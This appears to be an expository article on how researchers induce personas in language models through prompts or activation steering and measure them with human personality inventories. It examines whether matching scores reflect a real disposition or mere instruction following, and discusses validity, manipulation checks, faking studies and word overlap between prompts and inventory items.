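# Measuring personas induced in language models through prompting or steering

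## What it means to give a model a persona and test it

Researchers often give a personality to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They describe a character or a level of some trait, called an induced persona, and have the model answer in that role. They then give it a personality questionnaire, or inventory, that psychologists wrote for people. An inventory is a standard set of statements to rate, with fixed rules for turning the ratings into trait scores. If the scores move in the intended direction, the researchers usually conclude that the model has adopted the personality.

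In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave a model a persona by telling it to "respond in a way that matches this description" and supplying a self-description. At the highest of nine levels of extraversion, the description read "extremely extraverted, extremely energetic, extremely talkative" and so on through seven adjectives. The model then rated statements such as "I am the life of the party" on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers repeated this with 50 short biographies attached to the adjectives (one person bakes pies, another drives a truck), so that the result would not depend on a single wording. For Flan-PaLM 540B, a Google model and the largest in the study, the median extraversion score was 4.98. When the adjectives were ones such as "extremely introverted" and "extremely silent", the median was 1.07.

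The score of 4.98 can be interpreted in three ways. The model may have taken on an extraverted character, which the inventory detected. The score may also be evidence that the inventory works on models, since a questionnaire made for people gave the right reading on a machine. Or the model may have only rated the statements to match the words "extremely talkative" in its prompt.

### The model and its instructions

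A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. It writes by choosing one continuation after another. Serapio-García and colleagues collected ratings for inventory items by limiting the choice to the five continuations "1" to "5" and taking the most probable. They put each item in a separate prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. Each prompt repeated the self-description, followed by one statement and the rating scale. Because no prompt included the model's earlier ratings, any consistency across the 300 items had to come from the description and from what the model had learned in training.

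Many chatbots also have a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's first message. A persona fits naturally there. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) put each of its 30 persona descriptions at the start of the system prompt, before the task, and changed nothing else. Wherever the researcher puts the persona text, it is still part of the model's input when the inventory is given.

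A base model has only learned to continue text. An instruction-tuned model has been further trained on instructions paired with suitable responses, so it tends to do what the prompt asks. Persona studies depend heavily on this further training. When Serapio-García and colleagues gave two inventories to the base version of Meta's Llama 2 70B, its scores for the same trait on the two inventories had an average correlation of zero. For the version tuned for chat, the correlation was about 0.8. The models that answer inventories consistently are therefore the ones trained to follow instructions, which is part of why their answers are hard to interpret.

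### Two ways to induce a persona

The more common way is to describe the persona in a prompt. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, developed a prompting method that *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) breaks into three elements: a bare label ("you are extroverted"), a string of keywords such as "talkative" and "outgoing", and a short portrait that a language model writes from the keywords. For finer control, Serapio-García and colleagues drew up 104 trait adjectives and added qualifiers to them, so that level 4 of extraversion reads "a bit introverted", level 7 "extraverted" and level 9 "extremely extraverted". The level the researcher asks for is the target level. Other personas are whole characters. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B answered an inventory as each of 406 characters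 from films, games and other media. A character has no target level, so the researcher has to decide separately what score a faithful portrayal should get.

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes on as the model processes text. The researcher adds a vector, a fixed list of numbers of the same length, to the activations at one or more layers while the model runs. The vector points in a direction associated with the trait, which researchers find by comparing activations from text that differs in that trait. Adding a larger multiple of the vector should push the output further. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* used the inventory scores of its 406 characters to look for such a direction for each of five traits. Since the prompt need not mention the trait, steering might seem to remove the instruction from the experiment.

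Some researchers instead fine-tune a model toward a personality, as *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) notes. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, whereas prompting and steering act only while the persona text or vector is present.

### The traits and the inventories

Most of these studies use the Big Five, a model that describes personality by five broad traits. Jiang and colleagues list typical adjectives for each:

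- openness: curious, imaginative, artistic
- conscientiousness: organized, reliable, thorough
- extraversion: active, outgoing, talkative
- agreeableness: forgiving, generous, kind
- neuroticism: anxious, tense, unstable

Some inventories score emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, so anyone comparing two studies needs to check the direction of that scale. The Big Five grew partly out of the lexical hypothesis, the idea that languages develop words for the personality differences that matter to their speakers. This origin makes the traits convenient for work with language models, and it also means that the adjectives in a persona prompt and the statements in an inventory can come from the same vocabulary.

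Three inventories recur. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 short statements, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative". The IPIP-NEO, a free counterpart to the commercial Revised NEO Personality Inventory, has 300 statements, 60 for each trait. They come from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection, and describe habits and preferences more than they list adjectives. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), a study of simulated social networks, lists a 120-item version among the instruments in use. Jiang and colleagues built their own 120-item Machine Personality Inventory from the same pool and rephrased the statements to address the model as "you". The third inventory, HEXACO, uses a different model of personality with six traits. It adds honesty-humility, and scores on the other five traits do not all correspond exactly to their Big Five namesakes.

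### From ratings to a score

An item is positively keyed if agreement raises the trait score and reverse-keyed if agreement lowers it. Ratings on positively keyed items count as they are. The IPIP scoring rules reverse the ratings on reverse-keyed items, so 1 becomes 5, 2 becomes 4, and so on. On a five-point scale, this is the same as subtracting the rating from 6. The four statements below make up the extraversion scale of the Mini-IPIP6, a short IPIP inventory. The ratings are invented to show how a model with an extraverted persona might respond.

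| Item | Key | Rating | Value counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | + | 5 | 5 |
| Talk to a lot of different people at parties | + | 4 | 4 |
| Don't talk a lot | – | 1 | 5 |
| Keep in the background | – | 2 | 4 |

The values add up to 18. IPIP's instructions end with this sum, but Serapio-García and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues divide it by the number of items, which here gives 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Without the reversal, the same ratings would average 3.0, the midpoint of the scale, and the persona would not appear extraverted.

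Reverse-keyed items also catch a model that agrees with everything. If two of four items are reverse-keyed, ratings of 5 on all four count as 5, 5, 1 and 1, and again average 3.0. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that language models frequently endorse both a statement and its opposite, such as being an extrovert and being an introvert. For this reason Jiang and colleagues report the standard deviation of the counted values as well as their mean. On openness, BART, an early model without instruction tuning, scored exactly 3.00 with a standard deviation of 2.00, the widest spread that a mean of 3 allows. A model that gave the same extreme answer to every item would produce those figures if half of the items were reverse-keyed. The human averages were 3.44 for the mean and 1.06 for the standard deviation, so a reader who saw only the means would hardly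 suspect a problem with BART's answers.

### Reliability and validity

Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, studies whether a score can be trusted. The first requirement is reliability, the consistency of a measurement. A test is reliable if people's relative standing hardly changes when they take it twice, or if their answers to the items on one scale go together. For the four-item extraversion scale above, IPIP gives a correlation of 0.75 between scores taken one year apart. IPIP also advises that, for people, the order of the items and the number of response options generally matter very little. The same can't be assumed for a language model. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* cites evidence that a model's scores shift with paraphrase, item order and the preceding conversation.

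A reliable test may still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the attribute that the test is said to measure, and researchers look for several sorts of evidence. Serapio-García and colleagues illustrate them with a new test of depression:

- **Convergent validity** is agreement between different measures of the same attribute. People who score high on the new test should also score high on the Beck Depression Inventory, an established measure.
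- **Discriminant validity** is low agreement between measures of different attributes. The new test should correlate much less with a test of English proficiency than with the Beck inventory.
- **Criterion validity** is a relation between the score and something outside the test that theory links to it. For depression, this could be how often a person feels negative emotions.

Human studies compute these correlations across respondents. A single model under a single prompt is only one respondent, so there is nothing to correlate. To test validity, Serapio-García and colleagues therefore combined 50 biographies with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the rating scale, and treated each of the 1,250 combinations as one simulated respondent. Correlations from such a study look like those from human studies, but they describe how one model's answers vary across prompts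 that the researchers wrote.

### Two inferences and a rival explanation

Researchers draw two inferences from a match between persona and score. The first is that the induction worked. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* defends this use of questionnaires by arguing that many structured items test for a consistent trait better than a keyword search would. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* also requires induced personas to pass a questionnaire, and explicitly treats the result as only a check on the induction.

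In the second inference, researchers use the persona to validate the inventory. They know which persona they induced, so an inventory whose scores match it appears to measure what it should. Serapio-García and colleagues present their nine-level prompts partly as further evidence of construct validity. Some studies draw both inferences at once. Jiang and colleagues test induced models with their inventory, MPI, and with written scenarios, and say that by doing so "we validate MPI and demonstrate" that their prompting method works.

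The instruction-following explanation would undermine both if it were true. It holds that the score moved only because the model understood the requested trait and answered the items to match. A model told that it is talkative can agree that it "is talkative" just by recognising the word, without having any extraverted tendency. The competing disposition explanation holds that the induction created a general tendency in the model's responses, which the inventory detected and which would also appear in conversation, in decisions or in written stories.

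There is some evidence that a model's questionnaire scores can disagree with its other output. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that demographic personas shifted questionnaire answers in the direction expected for the group described, but shifted the probabilities that the models assigned to generated text in no coherent direction. Those personas described kinds of people, not trait levels, so the finding does not transfer directly to a prompt that says "extremely talkative". Gregory Serapio-García raised a similar concern in a Cambridge Judge Business School article, *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), where he said that a chatbot can report being very agreeable and yet "behave aggressively when carrying out real-world tasks with the same prompts". His study also compared inventory scores with social media posts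 that the models wrote. The inventory scores alone could not have shown which explanation was right, because both predict that Flan-PaLM 540B will score near 5 when its prompt calls it extremely extraverted and near 1 when its prompt calls it extremely introverted.

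## What agreement between persona and score could show

Researchers may cite a score like Flan-PaLM 540B's 4.98 in support of several claims, from the weak claim that the model understood a list of adjectives to the strong claim that it now has a tendency that would outlast the prompt. Readers need to know which claim a researcher is making before they can judge the evidence.

### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

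1. The model understood the prompt. The researcher can ask the model to restate the requested trait, or to say which of two people in a short description has it.
2. The model's item ratings moved. The researcher needs scores on the same items under a high target level, under a low one and without a persona.
3. Only the target trait moved. The researcher needs scores on every trait in the inventory. The target trait must still respond, because a model that ignored the persona would also leave the other traits unchanged.
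4. Other measures moved too. The researcher needs something other than ratings of statements, such as the model's choices in a task or an independent assessment of text it wrote.
5. The tendency lasts when the prompt is distant or gone. The researcher has to repeat the measurements after a stretch of unrelated conversation, or after deleting the persona text.

The claims are ordered by how much a researcher has to show, but a later claim can hold where an earlier one fails. For example, an extraverted persona might change a model's stories and decisions but also raise its openness score. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a prompt that changes only a simulated user's attitude to risk, but may also lead the model to choose a different colour of phone case. They call a manipulation selective only if the colour choice stays the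 same and the choice between risky and safe options still changes.

Claims about lasting tendencies need particular care with prompted models because a prompt, unlike fine-tuning, does not change the weights, so the persona cannot carry over into a new conversation. Within one conversation, a researcher can test whether the persona survives many turns, or whether the model's own earlier replies sustain it after the description is removed. Serapio-García and colleagues used only single-turn tasks, so they did not test persistence, and they recommend multi-turn dialogue tasks as a next step.

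### Which results can separate the two explanations

A result favours one explanation over another if it is more probable under the first than under the second. The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and it tells a reader how far to shift the odds:

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result under the disposition explanation ÷ its probability under the instruction-following explanation)

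These probabilities are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose that a persona and its score agree with probability 0.95 under both explanations, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1. A sceptic who put the odds of a disposition at 1 to 4 before the study should still put them at 1 to 4 afterwards, no matter how close the agreement is or how many times the researcher repeats the study. Agreement does count against the possibility that the prompt had no effect. If the scores would match the persona by luck only 5% of the time, the ratio against that possibility is 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1.

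Now suppose the researcher gives the model a decision task with no obvious connection to the requested trait, and the predicted shift has probability 0.7 under the disposition explanation and 0.2 under the instruction-following explanation. The task is worth running because either outcome would change the odds. If the shift appears, it favours a disposition by 3.5 to 1, and a reader who began with even odds should give a disposition a probability of about 78%. If the shift does not appear, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8, and the result favours instruction following by about 2.7 to 1.

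Two such results would combine to give 12.25 to 1, but only if they are independent under each explanation. If the second task closely resembles the first, a model that shifted in one will nearly always shift in the other, and the second result adds little. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) reached the same conclusion without numbers in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, giving more weight to successful predictions about diverse kinds of behaviour than to predictions about very similar ones.

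The table applies this reasoning to the checks available in a persona study.

| Check | Prediction if the model only follows the instruction | Prediction if the induction created a general tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the target trait | Close match with the target level | Close match with the target level |
| Items that share no wording with the persona prompt | Match weakens where the link to the requested trait is hard to see | Match holds |
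| Scores on other traits | Little change, except on items that seem relevant to the requested trait | Little change, or changes like those that accompany the trait in people |
| A second inventory of the same trait | Agrees with the first | Agrees with the first |
| Activation steering with no trait words in the prompt | No shift, unless the vector itself conveys the requested trait | Shift in the steered direction |
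| Text and decisions outside the inventory | Shift where the task plainly calls for the trait, little elsewhere | Shift in both kinds of task |
| Persona prompt many turns back | Shift fades as newer instructions take over | Shift carries over into new tasks |

The evidence in the row on text and decisions does little to establish which explanation is right, because a capable model can follow an instruction to match a description when it writes a story just as it can when it rates a statement. For example, the social media posts that Serapio-García and colleagues collected came from the same persona prompts as the inventory scores. A shift in those posts might have a probability of 0.9 under one explanation and 0.8 under the other (again invented figures), a ratio of about 1.1. The shift does show that the persona affects more than ratings, which supports the claim that other measures moved.

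### An unvalidated persona and an unvalidated inventory

When researchers validate an inventory with an induced persona, the persona serves as the criterion, the outside standard against which psychologists check a test. Cronbach and Meehl warned that a criterion may be no more valid than the test. In their example, a psychologist suspects that patients who count the dots in a test figure are compulsively rigid, and checks this against psychiatrists' ratings. One patient does not count the dots, but his psychiatrist rates him as rigid. When asked why, the psychiatrist describes an easy-going man who leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl saw no reason to consider this a better sign of rigidity than counting dots. They wrote that if several tests and the psychiatrist's ratings all correlate, the proper conclusion is that they all assess some common factor.

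A correlation between persona and score does not show what caused it. If a model prompted to be extraverted scores high on an extraversion inventory, the cause may be an extraverted tendency in the model or only wording shared by the prompt and the inventory. Disagreement is no easier to interpret, because if the score does not change, the induction may have failed, the inventory may not work on models, or the researcher's idea of the trait may be wrong.

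Cronbach and Meehl use temperature to illustrate a legitimate way out of the circle. People first trusted the mercury thermometer because its readings roughly agreed with what felt hot or cold. They came to trust it more than touch because observers agreed on its readings, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and the readings had an almost linear relation to the pressure of a gas. Later, the kinetic theory explained why mercury expands with heat. The initial agreement with touch was a reason to continue, but most of the evidence for the thermometer's validity came from the other relations. For an inventory given to models, the comparable evidence would have to come from behaviour that the persona prompt does not describe.

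Very close agreement can be a warning sign. Cronbach and Meehl expected churchgoers and non-churchgoers to differ on a scale of attitudes toward the church, but also to overlap, because going to church and approving of it are different things. A perfect split would suggest that the scale measured attendance instead of attitudes. Medians of 4.98 and 1.07 leave little room for overlap. This is less of a concern here, because the researchers requested the two extremes of the trait, but it matters when a study presents near-perfect separation as its best evidence.

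*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed a stricter and simpler standard, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A persona experiment shows that the prompt causes the scores to vary, because the researcher changes the prompt and holds the rest fixed. The prompt could change an attribute of the model, which then changes the ratings, or it could change the ratings directly, as the model compares each statement with the description. The inventory would be valid on this standard only in the first case, but the scores would look the same in both.

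### What a manipulation check establishes

Researchers who use the inventory only to check the induction make a more modest claim. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) describes a classic example from Schachter's work on anxiety and the wish for company. A stern experimenter in a white lab coat told participants that they would receive a series of electric shocks. The participants rated their anxiety, then said whether they wanted to wait alone or with others. The anxiety ratings were the manipulation check. They proved useful because in some follow-up experiments the threat did not make participants significantly more anxious overall.

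Unlike a threat of electric shocks used to induce anxiety, a persona prompt often contains the answer to the inventory that follows it. Telling a model that it is "extremely anxious" and then asking whether it is anxious resembles handing participants a card that reads "you are anxious" and asking them how anxious they are. High ratings would show that they had read the card. An inventory that repeats the prompt's vocabulary therefore works mainly as an attention check, which Hauser and colleagues describe as a separate type of check that establishes that participants noticed the treatment at all.

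Hauser and colleagues found manipulation checks in 204 of 614 empirical articles in psychology journals. In 180 of those, the check was verbal and always came at the same point in the procedure. Their main objection to verbal checks is that the questions can change what they are meant to measure. In one experiment they cite, inducing sorrow lowered people's satisfaction with their lives in general, but not if the researchers first asked participants about their feelings. A model's inventory ratings can have a similar effect if they stay in the conversation, because they become part of the input for the next task. Agreeing with 30 statements about liking parties can then act as a second persona prompt. Unlike researchers who study people, those who study models can avoid this by starting a new conversation for each measure.

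Hauser and colleagues also point out that a successful check does not rule out confounding variables. If a persona prompt makes a model both more extraverted and more verbose, a rise in the extraversion score does not show which change affected its behaviour in a later task. They suggest behavioural measures and pilot tests as safer alternatives to verbal checks inside the experiment.

Ren and colleagues found that models can state a persona accurately without keeping to it in their choices, so a self-report check can pass when it should fail. They told models that a simulated user had no colour preference and had them choose between investment funds for that user. The models reported this correctly, but colour labels on the funds' brochures, which were unrelated to returns, still shifted the estimated effect of the user's risk preference by 25.5 percentage points.

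### People and models told to fake

Psychologists have long known that instructions can change inventory scores. In a standard experiment, people complete an inventory twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. When they try to impress, their scores move toward the more desirable end of each trait, but nobody concludes that they have become more conscientious or less neurotic. Cronbach and Meehl listed such experiments, with instructions to "tell the truth" or to look good to an employer, among the evidence that sets upper limits on a test's validity. They reasoned that if a passing influence can change scores over a wide range, a single score is a poor guide to someone's typical behaviour.

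*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) reports the nearest counterpart experiment on language models. It used 50 synthetic personas, each with target values on all of the Big Five, described with the trait adjectives of Serapio-García and colleagues. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered as each persona under two instructions. The honest instruction was to answer as honestly as possible, and the fake-good one was to give a really good impression. The persona and the items were the same in both conditions.

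The models also answered in two formats. In the conventional one, they rated 60 statements separately on a seven-point scale. In the other, they saw the same statements in 30 pairs and indicated on a seven-point scale which of the two was more accurate. Each pair combined two almost equally desirable statements about different traits, such as "Am the life of the party" and "Enjoy wild flights of fantasy", so a respondent who wants to look good gains little by preferring either. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the statements' desirability for this pairing. In a separate check on 100 trait adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings.

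Okada and colleagues estimated trait scores with a statistical model of how each item relates to the traits, then subtracted each persona's honest score from its fake-good score. For each model and trait, they divided the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts to get an effect size. They reversed the sign for neuroticism so that a positive value always means a shift in the desirable direction. The effect size depends on how consistent the faking is as well as how far it goes, so a modest shift produces a large value if it is nearly the same for every persona.

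Scores shifted significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait with separate ratings, but for only 4 with matched pairs. Some models still shifted noticeably on the matched pairs. Okada and colleagues describe the shifts on separate ratings as similar in size to those in a 2023 meta-analysis of people told to fake, but caution that the human studies used various instruments and scoring methods. Under the honest instruction, scores from matched pairs correlated less closely with the personas' target values than scores from separate ratings did, although most correlations stayed at 0.5 or above. This may be partly because 30 comparisons give fewer responses to score than 60 ratings.

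The experiment shows that a sentence about how to answer can change a model's scores on every trait while its persona description stays the same. Someone who saw only the fake-good scores would misjudge the assigned persona. The matched pairs address the distortion caused by the pull of desirable answers, but they do not show why a persona changes the scores. A model told that it is "extremely talkative" can still choose a statement about parties over one about fantasy by matching it to that phrase.

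### Construct validity or instruction following

Induced change may still be a way to validate a test. Cronbach and Meehl recommended it when differences between individuals are hard to assess by other means. Their example is the tendency to remember unfinished tasks better than finished ones. A psychologist who thinks this tendency reflects personal involvement can use instructions to make some tasks more involving and see whether the difference in recall grows. Serapio-García and colleagues have a similar case for counting their nine-level prompts as evidence of construct validity. If an inventory measures extraversion in a model's output, then raising that extraversion step by step should raise the score at each step. Scores from a useless inventory would be unlikely to rise in order across nine levels.

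Serapio-García and colleagues also validated inventory scores against responses to other questionnaires. They recognised that these questionnaires had not been validated for language models, so the agreement could have come from the shared format, and they added the social media posts to address this.

Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, did almost the same thing but concluded less from it. They prompted three models toward high and low levels of the six HEXACO traits and confirmed that each score moved in the requested direction. They called this result "single-trait instruction following" and wrote that it "establishes legibility, not fidelity". They meant that the model adjusts its self-report to suit the named trait, but the relations among the traits may still differ from those in people. They tested those relations separately.

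The two papers disagree less about the observations than about what to infer from them. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the abilities that let a model follow instructions and understand language also help it emulate personality traits, and they do not treat instruction following as a rival explanation. That may well be true, and it would explain why instruction-tuned models give more consistent scores. But it makes the shaping result weaker evidence for the inventory, because a model with those abilities would produce the nine steps whether or not it had any wider tendency. The prompts use the kind of qualifiers common in rating scales, so a model could turn "a bit introverted" into a rating near the middle just by understanding the phrase. On the shaping result alone, the conclusion of Feng and colleagues is safer.

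Cronbach and Meehl, borrowing a distinction from Gulliksen, consider coaching that raises pupils' scores on a test of intellectual functioning. If the coaching also improves their schoolwork, the scores should rise. If the pupils have only become better at taking tests, the rise counts against the test. A persona prompt is a form of coaching, so interpreting its effect on a model's inventory scores requires knowing how it affects the model's behavior outside the inventory.

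### If a trait is only a pattern of outputs

One reply rejects the choice between the two explanations. On this view, a language model has no personality behind its outputs. Calling it extraverted just means that it produces extraverted text under a certain prompt, and if following an instruction produces that text, then following the instruction is having the trait. Okada and colleagues take a position close to this when they interpret scores as "behavioral response tendencies under standardized prompts" and not as evidence of human-like inner dispositions. Human psychology also gives the reply some support, because personality there commonly means a characteristic pattern of thought, feeling and behaviour. The comparison with faking is less damaging on this view too. A job applicant's faked answers can misrepresent how the applicant usually behaves, but a chatbot that always runs with a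 persona in its system prompt may have no other usual behaviour.

Cronbach and Meehl allowed for constructs of this kind, which they called inductive summaries. Such a construct only describes a cluster of behaviours that go together, without referring to a hidden process. It still yields predictions that can fail, because researchers have observed only part of the cluster. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who finds that scores on tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general knowledge and similarities correlate, and who concludes that intelligence is the manipulation of words. If a block-design test with instructions given in pantomime also belongs to the cluster, the purely verbal summary becomes doubtful.

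Using "extraverted" only to describe a model's outputs removes the question of whether there is something behind them, but leaves open how far the pattern extends. If the word covers only the ratings of these items under this prompt, agreement between persona and score is all the evidence needed. The claim is then only that the ratings moved, which gives no reason to expect anything about the model's conversation or decisions. If the word also covers conversation and decisions, the researcher has to sample them.

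Most of the five claims can therefore still be made in some form. Two of them, that the model understood the prompt and that its ratings changed, do not depend on any theory of traits. Two others, that only the target trait changed and that other measures changed too, become claims about the shape of the pattern and need the same evidence as before. The fifth, persistence, can be only partly kept, because a researcher can test whether the pattern holds when the prompt is 50 turns back, but a trait defined as a pattern under a prompt cannot persist after the prompt is removed.

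Validity is harder to establish in the sense of Borsboom and colleagues, who require the attribute to cause the scores. If the attribute is the pattern of outputs, the ratings are part of that pattern, so it does not cause them. To say that the inventory measures extraversion in this sense, a researcher has to propose a separate cause of the ratings, such as a state of the model's activations that also affects its other output, and then show that changing that cause changes the scores.

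Researchers can reasonably choose either definition, but they have to say which one they are using. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks on others, while another also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not.

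## Writing the persona prompt and keeping the test out of it

A persona prompt has to describe a trait clearly enough for the model to act on it, but if it repeats the inventory's statements, the model can answer the test by matching those statements to the prompt. Common ways of writing these prompts differ in how precisely they set the trait level and how much of the inventory they reveal.

### Ways to describe a trait

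The shortest prompt is a bare label, such as "You are an extraverted person". It names a trait but doesn't specify how strong the trait should be or what it covers. A label may also work for some traits but not others. Jiang and colleagues used labels as a baseline for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and scored the answers on their own inventory, MPI. Compared with using no persona, the extraversion label raised the model's extraversion score from 4.00 to 4.58, but the neuroticism label lowered its neuroticism score from 3.12 to 2.83. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* notes that prompts in earlier work with TRAIT, a benchmark of 8,000 items, similarly had limited success in eliciting undesirable traits such as psychopathy.

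Keywords, as in "You are talkative, outgoing and energetic," define the trait more closely, but they are also the words most likely to appear in an inventory. The way a researcher chooses them can increase this overlap. In another baseline, Jiang and colleagues used a program to search a list of candidate words for the three that worked best for each trait. The program scored the words by their effect on the BFI-S, a 15-item inventory that is one of the sources of MPI's items. It may therefore have selected words for their effect on statements that also appeared in the final test. If so, the advantage was small, because the chosen words produced scores of 4.54 on extraversion and 2.75 on neuroticism, slightly below those from the bare labels.

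In Jiang and colleagues' main method, Personality Prompting (P²), the model under test turns keywords from psychological studies into a short portrait, which goes before every item. For a low level of the trait, a language model first supplies antonyms of the keywords. A portrait might say "You enjoy meeting people and are usually the one who starts the conversation" (an invented example). P² raised extraversion no further than the label had, but it brought neuroticism to 3.75 and openness to 4.54, compared with 4.12 for the label.

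When a model writes the portrait, it may add traits the researcher didn't ask for or write sentences that closely resemble inventory items. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models the answers to a 24-item personality questionnaire and asked them to invent a person who fitted those answers, including the person's gender, political orientation and six other attributes. They then changed the answers to produce the highest possible score on psychoticism, a trait in Hans Eysenck's theory associated with aggression and disregard for convention. Among GPT-4o's personas, the share with a non-binary gender rose from 29% to 89%, and the share with progressive politics from 35% to 98%. If such a persona later behaves differently in a task, any of these additions could be the cause.

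Graded adjectives give the most control over the trait level. Serapio-García and colleagues started from a list of 70 adjectives compiled by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg and expanded it to the 104 in their prompts, which form pairs of opposites such as "silent" and "talkative". The qualifiers then produce nine levels:

| Level | Wording for one pair |
|---|---|
| 1 | extremely silent |
| 2 | very silent |
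| 3 | silent |
| 4 | a bit silent |
| 5 | neither silent nor talkative |
| 6 | a bit talkative |
| 7 | talkative |
| 8 | very talkative |
| 9 | extremely talkative |

This scheme lets a researcher test whether scores rise in order with the target level, which none of the other prompts allows. Serapio-García and colleagues matched its adjectives to the 30 facets, or narrower traits, that the IPIP-NEO measures, and a psychometrician wrote more adjectives for facets that had too few. The full list therefore covers each trait well, but it also resembles an outline of the test.

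### The vignette test of P²

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether P² changed anything besides inventory answers. They gave GPT-3.5 short vignettes of everyday situations and had it write essays about what it would feel and do. In one, the model with an extraverted persona would "take the opportunity to introduce myself to the other guests", while the one with an introverted persona would look for "a quiet corner". Online participants compared each essay with one written without a persona and judged whether the trait had increased or decreased. Fifty participants judged essays from P² and another 50 judged essays from the keyword search. The table gives the percentage who recognised the intended direction.

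| Trait | Keywords, high | Keywords, low | P², high | P², low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 63 | 53 | 77 | 90 |
| Conscientiousness | 70 | 42 | 73 | 45 |
| Extraversion | 82 | 82 | 90 | 92 |
| Agreeableness | 92 | 66 | 88 | 84 |
| Neuroticism | 58 | 70 | 68 | 74 |

With only two possible answers, guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Participants clearly recognised both directions of extraversion, but not low conscientiousness. Even with 100 participants, the evidence is limited because the questionnaire contained only one essay for each trait and direction. A figure such as 90% describes how 50 people judged a single essay, and another essay from the same prompt might have scored higher or lower. The participants also knew which trait to look for, so they had no reason to report changes in other traits.

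### When the prompt and the inventory share words

The level 7 extraversion prompt from Serapio-García and colleagues reads "I'm extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive, and adventurous." The BFI includes the statement "I see myself as someone who is talkative". A model can rate it correctly just by matching "talkative" to the same word in its prompt. The level 3 prompt contains "silent", so the model only has to match that word to its opposite.

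Serapio-García and colleagues largely avoided this leak by scoring their nine-level prompts on the IPIP-NEO, where most statements describe habits. A researcher who borrows their adjectives but uses the BFI because it is shorter will reintroduce the leak.

Prompts that describe habits can leak in the same way into inventories that ask about habits. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *BIG5-CHAT* that researchers often take persona descriptions from the same questionnaires they later use for testing. Their example, "You are the life of the party", is an IPIP item put in the second person. They warn that this can bias the result, because the model may fit particular wording without generalising to other situations. They also consider such descriptions meaningless for a system that does not go to parties. They do not measure how large the bias is.

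To induce traits without using the questionnaire's sentences, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100,000 short dialogues in which one speaker shows a high or low level of a trait. But when they tested the fine-tuned models, their instructions still named the trait and specified its level.

The persona prompt and the test overlap completely when the persona is built from answers to the test itself. Amidei and colleagues generated personas from answers to a 24-question inventory, then gave the personas the same questions. Similar answers the second time show that the persona preserved the information in the original answers, which is useful to know when generating a simulated population. Their comparison with a second questionnaire, the BFI, is more useful as evidence about a trait. They predicted that extraversion and neuroticism scores would correlate across the two questionnaires.

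### Measuring the overlap

The simplest measure of overlap is the share of test items that contain a content word from the prompt. The researcher lists the words in both texts, drops common ones such as "I" and "a", and looks for matches. Counting matching roots as well as identical words works best, since "talk" hints at the answer nearly as much as "talkative" does. The table compares the level 7 extraversion prompt with seven extraversion items from the BFI, the Mini-IPIP6 and the MPI.

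| Item | Same word | Same root |
|---|---|---|
| Is talkative (BFI) | yes | yes |
| Talk to a lot of different people at parties (Mini-IPIP6) | no | yes |
| Don't talk a lot (Mini-IPIP6) | no | yes |
| Am the life of the party (Mini-IPIP6) | no | no |
| Keep in the background (Mini-IPIP6) | no | no |
| Feel comfortable around people (MPI) | no | no |
| Let things proceed at their own pace (MPI) | no | no |

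One in seven items shares a word with the prompt, and three in seven share a root. The reverse-keyed item "Don't talk a lot" counts as a match because a model told it is "talkative" can reject that item as easily as it can accept "is talkative".

*Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* cites studies in which simple programs identified single traits by weighing the words in a text, with 60–80% accuracy where guessing would give 50%. The paper mentions this as a reason to prefer questionnaires, which require consistent answers to many items. This advantage shrinks if the prompt uses the same words as the items.

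Word counts miss paraphrases. "Am the life of the party" has no word in common with the prompt, but hardly anyone would fail to connect it with "extraverted" and "bold". Text embeddings can pick up such connections. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors agree in direction:

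similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results, and the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they have no relation.

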